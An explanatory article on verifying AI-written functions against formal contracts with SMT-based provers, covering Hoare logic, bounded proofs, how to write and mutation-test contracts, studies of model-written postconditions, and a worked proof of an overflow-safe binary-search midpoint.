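# Checking AI-generated functions against contracts with a prover on bounded inputs

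## Contracts, provers and bounded checks

A contract is a pair of conditions on a function. The precondition must be true of the inputs when the function starts, and the postcondition must be true when it returns. A programmer can test a contract by running the function on some inputs, while a prover is a program that decides whether any allowed input can break the contract. Since many functions accept infinitely many inputs, people often run a prover within bounds, such as arrays of at most eight elements. A completed proof covers every allowed input within those bounds. The method is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the function.

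### A three-line function and its contract

The following Python function divides a sum of money, in whole cents, among a number of people and returns each person's share. The double slash divides and rounds down.

```python
def share(total, people):
    each = total // people
    return each
```

A reasonable precondition is `total >= 0` and `people >= 1`. A reasonable postcondition is `each * people <= total < (each + 1) * people`, which means that the payments together never exceed the total and the remainder is too small to give everybody one more cent. For example, ten cents split among three people gives three cents each, which satisfies the postcondition because 9 ≤ 10 < 12.

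Suppose another piece of code, the caller, runs `share(10, 0)` and the program crashes. Under the contract the bug is in the caller, because it must supply at least one person. A programmer with only the error message would start looking in `share`, because the crash happens on its second line. Suppose instead that the second line rounds up, so that `share(10, 3)` returns 4. The caller's input now meets the contract, but the function pays out twelve cents from a sum of ten, so the bug is in the function.

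Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, stated as a general rule in *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) that a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function. He compared this to hiring a courier who accepts parcels of up to five kilograms and delivers them within four hours. A customer who hands over a heavier parcel has no claim to delivery. Likewise, a function whose precondition fails may crash, run forever or return nonsense without breaking its contract.

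The programmer decides how to divide the work between a function and its callers. Without `people >= 1` in the precondition, `share` itself has to deal with zero people, and the postcondition has to describe the result in that case. A stronger precondition means more work for callers and less for the function. Meyer insisted that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an `if` statement in the function's body, never in both. Many textbooks of the time recommended checking everything everywhere in case somebody else forgot. Meyer objected that the extra checks are themselves code, and more code brings more bugs.

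Tools can apply the rule of blame automatically. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs on which a Python function breaks its contract. One function requires a number that is zero or more, and a second function calls it with `z - 10` without restricting `z`. CrossHair reports the failure against the second function. Its programmer can test `z` before the call or add the precondition `z >= 10`. Adding the precondition makes callers of the second function responsible for meeting it.

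### The Hoare triple

Logicians write a contract and its code on one line, as a Hoare triple:

{P} S {Q}

P is the precondition, S the code and Q the postcondition. The triple reads: if P is true before S starts, then Q is true when S finishes. For the function above it becomes

{total ≥ 0 ∧ people ≥ 1} each := total // people {each · people ≤ total < (each + 1) · people}

where ∧ means "and", and := gives a variable its value. The notation goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote it as P{Q}R. Readers of the original should take care, because there Q is the program and R the postcondition. As Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, explain, the braces later moved to the conditions so that authors could insert further conditions between the lines of a program.

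There is a catch in the words "when S finishes". What if S never finishes? Hoare saw the problem and told his readers to understand the triple with the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". Logicians therefore distinguish two properties. For every input:

- partial correctness: if P is true and S returns, then Q is true;
- total correctness: if P is true, then S returns and Q is true.

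Hoare's example program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. With x = 7 and y = 2, the remainder goes 7, 5, 3, 1, and the program stops with q = 3. That run covers one pair of inputs, but Hoare proved for all nonnegative whole numbers x and y that whenever the program stops, r is smaller than y and x = r + y · q.

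The nonnegative inputs include y = 0. In that case the loop subtracts nothing, the test 0 ≤ r stays true, and the program runs forever. Hoare's theorem is still correct, because a program that never returns cannot give a wrong answer. To prove total correctness, Apt and Olderog add the precondition y > 0 and identify a quantity, here r, that shrinks on every pass and cannot drop below zero.

Under partial correctness, a function containing only an endless loop satisfies every postcondition. A report that a contract is "proven" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether the prover established partial or total correctness.

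### From Hoare to design by contract

In 1949 Alan Turing gave a talk on how to check a large routine, and Apt and Olderog begin their history with it. Turing proposed that the programmer write down "definite assertions which can be checked individually", from which the correctness of the whole program would follow. He worked through a program for factorials as an example, and he also wanted a quantity that decreases until the machine stops. In 1967 Robert Floyd turned assertions into a full formal method for programs drawn as flowcharts. Hoare, who credited Floyd, adapted the method to programs written as text.

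Hoare's case for proofs was partly economic. Programmers tested a program on particular cases until they were convinced it worked, which often took more than half of a project's time. He also saw two uses for the conditions on a subroutine, the 1969 term for a function. Once proven, they can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls the subroutine. A programmer can also replace the subroutine with another that satisfies the same conditions, because the callers' proofs don't depend on its internals. Forty years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that he had wanted axioms strong enough for programmers to take responsibility for the correctness of their code, yet weak enough to permit many implementations.

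He warned that program proving would be hard even for highly skilled programmers and would not spread until much more powerful techniques existed.

Meyer moved the conditions from the proof into the program. In Eiffel, a function's precondition goes in a `require` clause and its postcondition in an `ensure` clause. Callers can read there what to supply and what to expect, without studying the function's body. A compiler option turns the clauses into runtime checks. Meyer named Floyd, Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra as his sources on program proving, and he added the business vocabulary of clients, suppliers and obligations.

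*Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) brings the two lines back together by using the same Eiffel clauses for both. A testing tool evaluates the clauses as the program runs, while a prover called AutoProof uses them without running the program.

### What the solver's three answers mean

AutoProof, CrossHair and many other tools rely on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a general-purpose program that takes a logical formula with unknowns, such as numbers or arrays, and searches for values that make the formula true. The solver does not handle functions or contracts directly, so the prover first translates the code into a formula. The solver then searches for a counterexample, meaning inputs that satisfy the precondition but make the code produce a result that violates the postcondition.

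Such inputs exist for the faulty `share` that rounds up. Splitting one cent between two people gives `each = 1`, and 1 · 2 is more than 1.

*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which most solvers follow, defines three possible answers: `sat`, `unsat` and `unknown`.

`sat` means that the solver found values that make the formula true. Because the formula describes a violation of the contract, these values are a counterexample, an input that the precondition allows and on which the function fails.

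`unsat` is the desired result. It means the solver has proved that no such values exist for any input the formula describes, not just that it stopped searching before finding any. If the formula describes only arrays of up to eight elements, the result applies only to those arrays.

`unknown` means that the search was inconclusive. *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of a tutorial for the widely used solver cvc5, gives two common reasons. The solver may have reached a limit on time or memory, or its method may be incomplete for that class of formulas. Better engineering cannot entirely remove this incompleteness, because no algorithm can decide every formula that multiplies unknown whole numbers. The postcondition of `share` multiplies two of them, though a solver may well be able to decide this particular case.

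An `unknown` result is not evidence for or against the contract. The SMT-LIB standard allows a solver to return values after an `unknown`, but those values need not satisfy the formula, so somebody should run the function on them before calling them a counterexample. Some provers' messages are also ambiguous. AutoProof reports only that a postcondition "may be violated", which, as Huang and colleagues point out, does not mean that the function is wrong. The code or the contract may be faulty, or the problem may exceed what the prover can do.

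### Four kinds of evidence for one contract

A programmer who has written a contract can check a function against it in four ways. All four take the contract as given, so none can show that it describes what people wanted.

| Evidence | Inputs it covers | Inputs it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime check | Those that occur while the program is in use | All that have not occurred yet |
| Sampled tests | Those that a person or a generator picked | All the others |
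| Bounded proof | All that the precondition allows, within stated limits | Those beyond the limits |
| Unbounded proof | All that the precondition allows | None |

An example from Huang and colleagues illustrates the differences. Their function is meant to return the largest element of an array. The precondition is that the array has at least one element. The postcondition is that no element exceeds the result and some element equals it. The function has a common bug in which the loop stops one step early, so it never reads the last element of an array with more than one element.

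A runtime check evaluates the contract each time the program calls the function. On the faulty version, it raises an error only when the function receives an array whose largest element is the last one. The error at least keeps the rest of the program from using the wrong number. The check covers few inputs, but they are the ones users care about, and it runs on the actual machine. It also slows every call. By default Eiffel checked only preconditions, partly because a library ready for release should contain fewer bugs than the newer program that calls it.

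Sampled tests evaluate the same contract before release, and they are very likely to catch the slip here. In a random array of ten different numbers, the largest comes last one time in ten, so the chance that a hundred such arrays all miss the slip is about one in 38,000. Sampling is much less likely to find a fault that depends on one rare value. If `share` took two 32-bit numbers and failed on a single pair, trying all of the roughly 18 billion billion pairs would take some 585 years at a billion tests per second.

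A bounded proof covers even rare values if they lie within its limits, so the choice of limits matters. A prover restricted to arrays of one element would correctly accept the faulty function, because the function does read the first element. If two elements are allowed, the contract fails on the array 0, 1, the counterexample that Huang and colleagues' tool presents. For loops, the limit is usually a number of passes. According to CProver's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, in the manual of the C prover CBMC, a proof with too few passes may miss faults that need more. CBMC can add a check, the unwinding assertion, that fails if a loop could run past the limit. If that check also holds, the limit leaves out no passes that the loop could make.

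Granberry and colleagues avoid the word "proof" when a search exhausts its bounded space. They treat the result only as strong evidence that the function meets its contract. Their caution is reasonable, because their search also relied on an approximate model of a database. In general, a bounded proof covers only inputs within the limits, and it requires the search to finish. CrossHair explored only 3.6% of their 5,406 functions exhaustively. For another 28.6%, it followed at least 25 paths through the code and found no violation, which is encouraging but falls short of a bounded proof.

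An unbounded proof removes the limits, but for a function with a loop it usually needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. For a function that finds the largest element of an array, the invariant is that the result so far is the largest of the elements read so far. When the loop has read the whole array, the postcondition follows, whatever the array's length. In Hoare's division program the invariant is x = r + y · q, and Apt and Olderog call its discovery essential for the proof to succeed. Having to find the invariant is the main drawback of an unbounded proof.

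Even an unbounded proof is a proof about a description of the program. Huang and colleagues note that it assumes the compiler and hardware preserve the program's meaning, and that it may be impossible to specify every property formally, including speed. Hoare had already noted that on some machines the largest number plus one is zero, so a proof that assumes a different overflow rule does not apply to them. Bounded proofs depend on the same assumptions.

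Someone has to decide whether to accept a function written by a language model. Sampled tests and proofs can inform that decision, but runtime checks on real use can only produce results after the function is in service.

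## Writing a contract and testing whether it says enough

Proofs and tests both take the contract as given, so its author should check that it covers the whole request before anyone tries to prove that the function satisfies it.

### From a request to a contract

Suppose somebody asks for a function that returns the numbers in a list in increasing order. The request doesn't mention empty lists or repeated numbers, so whoever writes the contract has to decide whether callers may pass them. Most people would expect a sorting function to handle both, so the precondition only requires the input to be a list of whole numbers.

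The postcondition takes a few attempts to get right. It could require the result to have the same length as the input. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) use this condition in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* to show how a contract can be too weak, since a function that sorts the list in decreasing order satisfies it. The postcondition could instead require the result to be in order, but then a function that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

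Requiring both conditions rules out both of these wrong functions. It still allows the answer 1, 1, 1 for the input 3, 1, 2, because that answer has the right length and never decreases. The result must also be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. "In order and a permutation of the input" captures the request. The length condition is no longer needed, because a permutation always has the same length as the original.

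A contract doesn't need a special language. Prasetya and colleagues write theirs as ordinary Python functions that return true or false, and the sorting contract looks like this in that form:

```python
from collections import Counter

def pre(s):
    return all(isinstance(x, int) for x in s)

def post(s, result):
    in_order = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    return in_order and Counter(result) == Counter(s)
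```

Here `zip` pairs each number with the next one, and `Counter` counts how often each number occurs.

In the last line, `s` must refer to the list as it was when the call began, because a Python function can change a list it receives. If the check used the changed list, a function could empty `s`, return an empty list and satisfy the postcondition. Contract languages therefore have a notation for earlier values, such as `\old` in the Java Modeling Language (JML). Language models often misuse this notation. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, inspected 50 incorrect sets of postconditions written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attributed 54% of the failures to misuse of the contract language, and more than half of the Java cases among these misused `\old`.

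The sorting example suggests a method that works for other requests too. After adding each clause, the writer looks for the simplest wrong program that satisfies the contract so far. Failing to think of one is a reason to stop adding clauses, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

### Partial and full postconditions

Prasetya and colleagues call a postcondition full if it accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. A partial postcondition also accepts every correct output, but it accepts some wrong ones too. "Same length" and "in order" are both partial for sorting, and so is their combination.

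A full postcondition may still allow several outputs for one input. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. If two lists tie for shortest, either is correct. A generated contract for this function required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. For the collection [[1], [2], [3]], the contract allowed the answer [9]. The prover still accepted the function, because it met this contract.

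A postcondition can also be too strong. Prasetya and colleagues describe one for the largest element of a list that also requires the result to be non-negative, so it rejects −2 as the largest of −5, −2 and −10. People usually discover this mistake when they investigate the counterexample that the prover reports against a correct function. When a postcondition is too weak, the proof succeeds and there is no counterexample to investigate, so they consider this the more dangerous error.

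An incomplete precondition admits inputs that callers should never pass, so the prover reports failures that aren't bugs. An overly strong precondition hides bugs, because the prover ignores every input it excludes. If it excludes all inputs, the proof is vacuous.

Research papers use "sound" and "complete" for these properties in conflicting ways, so "too weak" and "too strong" are clearer. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, call a contract sound if every violation of it is a real bug, and complete if every bug leads to a violation. Wang and colleagues call a contract sound if it is at least as strong as a reference contract, and complete if it is at most as strong. A postcondition that is too weak is therefore incomplete by the first definition and unsound by the second.

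A partial postcondition is sometimes enough. People may care about only one property, such as that the payments from `share` never exceed the total, and a proof of that property is useful. Full postconditions are also harder to write and to prove. Prasetya and colleagues compared contracts by running tests because many of their conditions were too complex for automated provers. The omission does need to be deliberate and recorded, so that nobody mistakes a proof that the output is in order for a proof that the function sorts.

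### Who should write the contract

The contract can come from a person, from a model that reads the request, or from a model that reads the finished code.

The person who requests a function knows best what the request means, but writing a contract takes time and training. Even the contracts that researchers use as answer keys are sometimes incomplete. Wang and colleagues screened 762 reference contracts for warning signs and had 61 of them reviewed. The reviewers found candidate defects in 36, of which 20 lacked a guarantee that the implementation provides. Because the 61 were chosen for their warning signs, their rate of candidate defects is a poor estimate of the rate among the other 701.

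One defective reference was for a function that finds the smallest element of an array. The reference didn't require the result to be an element of the array, so it would have accepted a number smaller than every element. Models had written 11 contracts for this task that the prover accepted, and all 11 included the missing requirement. After Wang and colleagues added the requirement to the reference, they could prove 10 of the 11 contracts equivalent to it.

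A model that writes a contract from a request works with the same ambiguous wording as a human author. One task from Prasetya and colleagues is to find the string with the longest "stutter", defined as a run of at least two of the same letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote postconditions that passed 93% of the tests but counted "11" as a stutter, even though the definition specifies letters. The researchers remark that a human programmer might miss this too.

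The model can write the contract before any code exists. In *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026), a fine-tuned model does this, and a validation step then checks the contract against the request for defects such as a missing clause. This step allows up to five repair attempts and doesn't use generated code or a reference program. A second model then writes the function from both the request and the contract, with instructions to follow the request where they conflict. This order prevents bugs in the code from reaching the contract. But if the contract contains a misreading of the request, the second model may repeat it in the code, and a proof that the code satisfies the contract will not expose the error.

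Finished code is much less ambiguous than a request, and models can use it well. Zhang and Zhai had five models write postconditions from a function's code, its comments, or both. The gap between how many postconditions were correct and how many also caught faults was largest when the models saw only comments. Adding comments to the code made little difference, which suggests that the code supplied most of the useful detail. However, any code the models saw was the original, which the benchmark treats as correct. The experiment therefore did not test the main risk of working from code, that the code itself may be wrong.

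That risk is easy to see with a faulty sorting function:

```python
def sort_numbers(s):
    return sorted(set(s))
```

Converting the list to a set removes repeated numbers, so the input 2, 1, 2 gives 1, 2. A model that sees only this code might reasonably write a contract saying that the result is strictly increasing and contains each distinct number of the input once. The function meets this contract on every input, so a prover would confirm it even though the contract requires the buggy behavior.

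Checking a contract against the code makes matters worse. AutoSpec and SpecGen, two earlier tools, let a model revise its specification until a verifier finds it consistent with the implementation. Richter and Wehrheim object that the resulting specification precisely describes the buggy code, making the bug impossible to detect. They didn't test this experimentally, but a process that discards every contract the code violates will also discard the correct contract when the code is wrong. A contract based on the code is still useful for noticing when a later edit changes the function's behaviour. But checking whether a new function does what people asked requires a contract based on the request.

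### The precondition that nobody wrote down

Requests often leave preconditions unstated, and models usually omit them when not told to write them. Richter and Wehrheim measured how much missing preconditions affect a prover, using HumanEval+, a set of 164 small Python problems. Its preconditions originated in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which added assertions such as `n > 0` to the problems, partly to filter ill-formed inputs out of automatically generated tests. In 92 of the problems, the precondition requires more than the right types.

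Richter and Wehrheim gave three models the function's signature and description but not its code. One prompt, from the earlier work nl2postcond, asked for only a postcondition, and the other asked for a precondition as well. Ten answers per problem, model and prompt produced 9,840 specifications. They first ran each specification on the benchmark's tests. Then they gave it to CrossHair with the correct reference program, also failing it if it admitted an input that the reference precondition excludes. A specification passed if CrossHair found no violation in 60 seconds.

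| Model | What the prompt asked for | Passed the tests | CrossHair found no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | Postcondition only | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 (Chat) | Both conditions | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o | Postcondition only | 75.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | Both conditions | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | Postcondition only | 59.1% | 11.5% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | Both conditions | 73.6% | 66.7% |

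The tests missed the problem because they contain only valid inputs, while CrossHair tries everything the precondition allows. When the prompt asked only for a postcondition, 75.8% to 82.0% of all generated specifications, depending on the model, failed because they admitted invalid inputs. These made up at least 85% of the failures. When the prompt asked for both a precondition and a postcondition, only 10.4% to 12.4% of specifications failed for this reason.

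In one problem, the program must return the largest prime factor of a number n, which the caller guarantees is above 1 and not prime. A generated postcondition required the result to be prime and to divide n. CrossHair reported that the correct program violated this postcondition for n = 1, although no caller should pass 1. The postcondition is also partial, because it would accept 2 as the largest prime factor of 12.

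Most of the difference in the table arises because the first prompt never asked for a precondition. Richter and Wehrheim therefore ran a fairer comparison by adding the reference precondition to every specification. The prompt that asked for both a precondition and a postcondition still did better, but only by about ten percentage points. Its postconditions passed in 70.6% to 84.0% of cases. Apparently models write somewhat better postconditions when they also have to specify the valid inputs. A pass is weaker than a proof here, because CrossHair often ran out of time before it had explored every input.

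The researchers then tested the contracts on 31 real bugs in student and puzzle programs. Given reference contracts, CrossHair could confirm 19 of the bugs. With generated contracts that had both preconditions and postconditions, it found 14, whichever of the three models had written them. With postconditions alone, it found between three and five. In one program, which converts a time into the angles of a clock's hands, the programmer had forgotten the hours after noon. The contract with a precondition led CrossHair to the input 12:00:00, where the program fails. The postcondition alone led it to an hour, minute and second of −1, which is not a valid time. Adding preconditions did not help Pynguin, a tool that generates tests, as much. It found seven or eight bugs with both conditions and six to nine with postconditions alone, because it spent much of its time on inputs that the preconditions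 exclude.

A reader might instead recover the missing precondition from the generated code, if that code checks its inputs. Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *ContractEval*, looked for such checks in programs written by five open models with 12 to 15 billion parameters. They had a model translate the assertions of 364 tasks into formulas, then used an SMT solver to produce inputs that violated chosen assertions while satisfying the rest. To exclude inputs that would crash any program, they kept only those on which the reference program ran normally without its assertions and failed with them.

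Programs generated from the ordinary task description passed the ordinary tests on 75% to 82% of tasks but rejected none of the bad inputs. When the prompt spelled out the input rules, the programs rejected 23% to 41% of the bad inputs. Adding a few examples of bad inputs raised this to between 49% and 53%, but the share of tasks solved fell to between 70% and 73%.

The zero is less alarming than it looks, because the ordinary prompt didn't ask for checks and Lim and colleagues counted only assertion errors as rejections. Under Meyer's rule, a function also doesn't have to handle inputs that its precondition excludes. But the result shows that generated code can leave out what its author assumed. For example, a function that looks for duplicates in a list of numbers will accept a word and return a plausible answer. Since the code doesn't state that the input must be a list of numbers, someone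 has to write that into the precondition.

The reference preconditions may themselves be wrong. Lim and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to check whether the assertions in 542 tasks from HumanEval+ and a similar benchmark matched the task descriptions. It classified 88.04% of them as matching. Even if o4-mini made some mistakes, a contract that disagrees with one of these references is not necessarily wrong.

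### How often models write a full postcondition

Prasetya and colleagues asked models for the full condition directly. They wrote 40 new tasks, adapted from HumanEval so that models couldn't recall the answers, and tested 7 proprietary and 17 open models. Each model received a description with a few examples, stated the condition in English and then coded it as a Python function. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, which gave 9,600 postconditions, plus 4,560 preconditions for the 19 tasks that had them. They accepted an answer if it agreed with a reference condition on every test, including tests with wrong outputs.

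Models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, and the proprietary models did better than the open ones, many of which failed to return usable code. No model solved all 40 tasks, and none solved the stutter task. More than half of the models could generally write postconditions that need statements like "for every element", even nested ones, but most models failed when the condition needed an explicit loop or recursion. On the typical task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's postconditions accepted no wrong outputs, compared with 5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. On some tasks, though, even the best models' postconditions accepted more than a quarter of the wrong outputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest proprietary model in the study, so current models may well do better.

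The study also shows that tests can easily make a contract look better than it is. The handwritten tests executed every branch of the reference programs, but adding automatically generated tests showed that 32 of Claude 3.7's accepted postconditions, or 9.6%, were wrong.

Contracts are harder to write for functions from real projects. Zhang and Zhai took 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects and counted a set of postconditions as correct if the original function satisfied it in all tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct sets in 62.9% of attempts and GPT-5 in 48.3%. A model can score well on this measure by writing weak postconditions that faulty code also satisfies. Zhang and Zhai also measured how many sets were both correct and able to catch every faulty version of the function in the benchmark. GPT-5 did better on this measure, with 25.5% to Claude's 20.7%.

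When Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 faults that correct postconditions had missed, they attributed 78% to weak conditions on the returned value. The typical clause checked a type, a rough range or a special case but did not check the main computation. Another 16% came from changes to an object's state that no clause covered. Longer functions were much harder to specify fully. Working from code alone, Claude wrote postconditions that caught every fault for 38.8% of functions under 20 lines, but for only 7.6% of those with 40 lines or more.

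### Testing the contract before the proof

Zhang and Zhai's count rests on mutation testing, a technique in which testers deliberately break a program in small ways. Each broken version is a mutant. Anybody can apply it to a single contract, and it doesn't need a prover:

1. Collect inputs for which the right output is known, from examples in the request or by working them out by hand. Outputs copied from the function under examination would bring its bugs back into the contract.
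2. Evaluate the contract on each of these pairs. The precondition and the postcondition must both be true.
3. Take a program that works and break it in many small ways, such as reversing a comparison or skipping a line. Discard any change that doesn't produce a wrong output on some valid input.
4. Run every mutant on the inputs. The postcondition must be false for at least one of them.
5. Look at each mutant that got through, and either add a clause that rejects it or record why the contract should allow it.

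Inputs that callers must not pass belong in the collection too, and the precondition must be false for them. Wang and colleagues write the conditions as formulas. With P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition, i for an input, o for a right output and o′ for a wrong one, a good contract satisfies

- P(i) ∧ Q(i, o) for a correct pair;
- P(i) ∧ ¬Q(i, o′) for a wrong output;
- ¬P(i) for an invalid input,

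where ¬ means "not". The second line includes P(i) so that a contract earns no credit for a wrong output by excluding a valid input.

The sorting contract makes a small worked example. Take four inputs with their right outputs: 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 2; the list containing only 5 stays as it is; and so does the empty list. Then take five mutants. Mutant A sorts in decreasing order, B always returns an empty list, C drops repeated numbers, D returns the input unchanged, and E replaces every number with the smallest. The strength score is

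strength = mutants rejected / all mutants.

| Postcondition | Correct pairs accepted | Mutants rejected | Strength | Mutants that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 40% | A, D, E |
| In order | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 40% | B, C, E |
| In order and same length | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 80% | E |
| In order and same distinct numbers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 80% | C |
| In order and a permutation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 100% | None |

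All five postconditions accept every correct pair, so correct examples alone can't distinguish them. Two of them score 80% but miss different mutants, so the list of surviving mutants is more useful than the score. The score also depends on the choice of inputs. Without the input 2, 1, 2, mutant C would behave like a correct program, so step 3 would discard it and the fourth postcondition would score 100%.

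When there is no working program to break, one can keep the inputs and alter the outputs instead. *Spec-Harness* (2026) creates up to five altered outputs for each correct input-output pair, using fixed rules for each type of value, and counts how many the postcondition rejects. *SpecRL* (2026) prompts a model for plausible wrong outputs, such as values that are off by one. In one of its examples, a contract for the largest element of an array requires more than one element and guarantees only that the result is zero or more. For the array 3, 7, 5, this contract would reject −1 but accept 6. Altered outputs are easy to produce, but they are risky when a request has several right answers, because an altered output may be one of them.

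A prover can also do step 4. According to *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the tool MutDafny changes the bodies of Dafny functions and runs the verifier again. If a changed function, or mutant, still verifies, the contract may be too weak. This check covers every input that the precondition allows, not just a handful of test inputs. However, the verifier may reject a mutant for a reason other than the postcondition, such as a loop invariant that no longer holds, and a weak postcondition then goes unnoticed.

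### Weak postconditions that pass the test

To measure how many weak contracts a good set of test cases would miss, Wang and colleagues altered the contracts instead of the programs. They started from contracts that they had proved equivalent to a reference, and weakened or strengthened one condition at a time, for example by deleting a clause or changing n > 0 to n ≥ 0. They kept 943 altered contracts that the prover still accepted for the unchanged function and had confirmed were different from the original contracts. Then they ran their test cases on these altered contracts.

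| Change to the contract | Altered contracts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Weaker precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Weaker postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| Stronger postcondition | 72 | 0 |
| Total | 943 | 771 |

Overall, the cases detected 81.8% of the changes. The zero in the fourth row is expected, because the function satisfies the stronger postconditions and so do its correct outputs. The weakened postconditions are more worrying, because 76 of the 415 (about 18%) passed every case. Another five gave no clear result. For the 76 that passed, the cases included no output that only the missing clause would have rejected.

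Weakened preconditions went undetected for a similar reason. In one task, the contract required N to be positive and an array to have exactly N elements. Wang and colleagues deleted the first requirement, which allowed N = 0. But every invalid input in the collection also broke another requirement, so the weakened precondition still rejected them all. Choosing invalid inputs that each break only one requirement, and wrong outputs that each violate only one guarantee, avoids this problem. For the sorting contract, mutant A violates only the ordering guarantee, and mutant C violates only the permutation guarantee.

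These alterations were artificial, so the percentages don't predict how often real mistakes slip through. Wang and colleagues also looked at contracts written by models. The prover had accepted 7,081 functions together with their generated contracts, but the test cases exposed a problem in 1,672 of these (23.6%). Another 4,749 passed every available case, but the researchers could prove equivalence to the reference contract for only 3,000 of them (63.2%). The other 1,749 are not all wrong, because a failed proof may only reflect the limits of the prover, and some of the reference contracts are too weak.

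## Proving a function that has no loops

Binary search finds a number in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the part that can still contain it. Each step needs a position midway between the lowest remaining position, `lo`, and the highest, `hi`. This Java function computes it:

```java
static int mid(int lo, int hi) {
    int s = lo + hi;
    int r = s / 2;
    return r;
}
```

The precondition is 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi and the postcondition is lo ≤ r ≤ hi. This postcondition is partial, because a function that always returns `lo` also satisfies it, but it is enough to keep the search inside the array. Java's 32-bit `int` type holds whole numbers from −2147483648 to 2147483647. When a sum exceeds the maximum, Java subtracts 2³² from it, so the result wraps around to a negative number.

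### From the contract to one formula

To check `mid`, a prover first works out which inputs lead to a correct result. In the 1970s Dijkstra gave a method for this, based on the weakest precondition: the least demanding condition under which the code finishes and makes the postcondition true. For an assignment, one takes the condition that must hold afterwards and replaces the variable with the expression on the right-hand side. Working backwards through `mid` gives three conditions:

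| Point in the function | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| After `r = s / 2` | lo ≤ r ≤ hi |
| Before `r = s / 2` | lo ≤ s / 2 ≤ hi |
| Before `s = lo + hi` | lo ≤ (lo + hi) / 2 ≤ hi |

The bottom row mentions only the inputs, and it is the weakest precondition of the whole body. The function is correct if its own precondition implies this condition. Huang and colleagues write the general rule as P ⟹ (b wp Q), where b is the body and "b wp Q" its weakest precondition for Q. For `mid` the rule becomes

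0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ⟹ lo ≤ (lo + hi) / 2 ≤ hi.

The solver searches for a counterexample, so the prover gives it the opposite claim, that the precondition holds and the postcondition fails:

0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ∧ ¬(lo ≤ (lo + hi) / 2 ≤ hi).

In the SMT-LIB language the same question looks like this:

```
(declare-const lo (_ BitVec 32))
(declare-const hi (_ BitVec 32))
(define-fun r () (_ BitVec 32)
  (bvsdiv (bvadd lo hi) (_ bv2 32)))
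(assert (and (bvsle (_ bv0 32) lo) (bvsle lo hi)))
(assert (not (and (bvsle lo r) (bvsle r hi))))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

`BitVec 32` is a 32-bit number, `bvadd` adds with wrap-around, `bvsdiv` divides and `bvsle` means "less than or equal to".

Some provers build the formula forwards instead. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover for Rust programs that relies on CBMC. CBMC gives each assigned value its own name and turns the assignments into equations, which for `mid` would be s₁ = lo + hi and r₁ = s₁ / 2. It then adds the claim that at least one check fails. The checks include the postcondition and others that the programmer never wrote, such as a check for division by zero.

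### The counterexample and the repair

One solution of the formula for `mid` is lo = 1 and hi = 2147483647. Their sum is 2147483648, one more than the maximum, so it wraps around to −2147483648. Half of that is −1073741824, which is less than `lo`. *Groovy 6 features for formal method advocates* (King, 2026) shows the same pair in the output of groovy-verify, an experimental Groovy prover that uses the SMT solver Z3.

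Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that his own binary search in Java's standard library had contained this bug for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program. Jon Bentley had published the same bug in his book *Programming Pearls*, where he proved the program correct and tested it. Bentley described the line as setting the midpoint to the average, rounded down, which is true for ordinary whole numbers but can fail for 32-bit ones. The bug appears only in arrays of about a billion elements or more, and Bloch wrote that arrays this large were inconceivable in the 1980s.

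About half of the pairs that the precondition allows cause an overflow, so random tests over the whole range would find the bug almost immediately, but tests on arrays of ordinary size would never find it. With the prover, nobody has to guess which sizes matter.

One of Bloch's repairs is to return `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`. To see why it works, let d = hi − lo.

1. Because 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, d lies between 0 and hi, so the subtraction cannot overflow.
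2. Half of d, rounded down, lies between 0 and d.
3. The result therefore lies between lo and lo + d, which is hi. Since it cannot exceed hi, the addition cannot overflow either.

The repaired function has no remaining counterexample, and groovy-verify accepts it. For the pair that broke the original, it now correctly returns 1073741824. The proof needs the precondition because, if `lo` could be negative, lo = −2 and hi = 2147483647 would make the subtraction overflow, and the function would return −1073741825.

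This proof covers every input without anyone choosing a bound, because the type limits the inputs and the function has no loops. But the proof only applies to 32-bit integers. The width of an `int` in C depends on the platform, and according to Debian's *cbmc* manual page, CBMC uses the architecture of the machine it runs on unless the user selects another.

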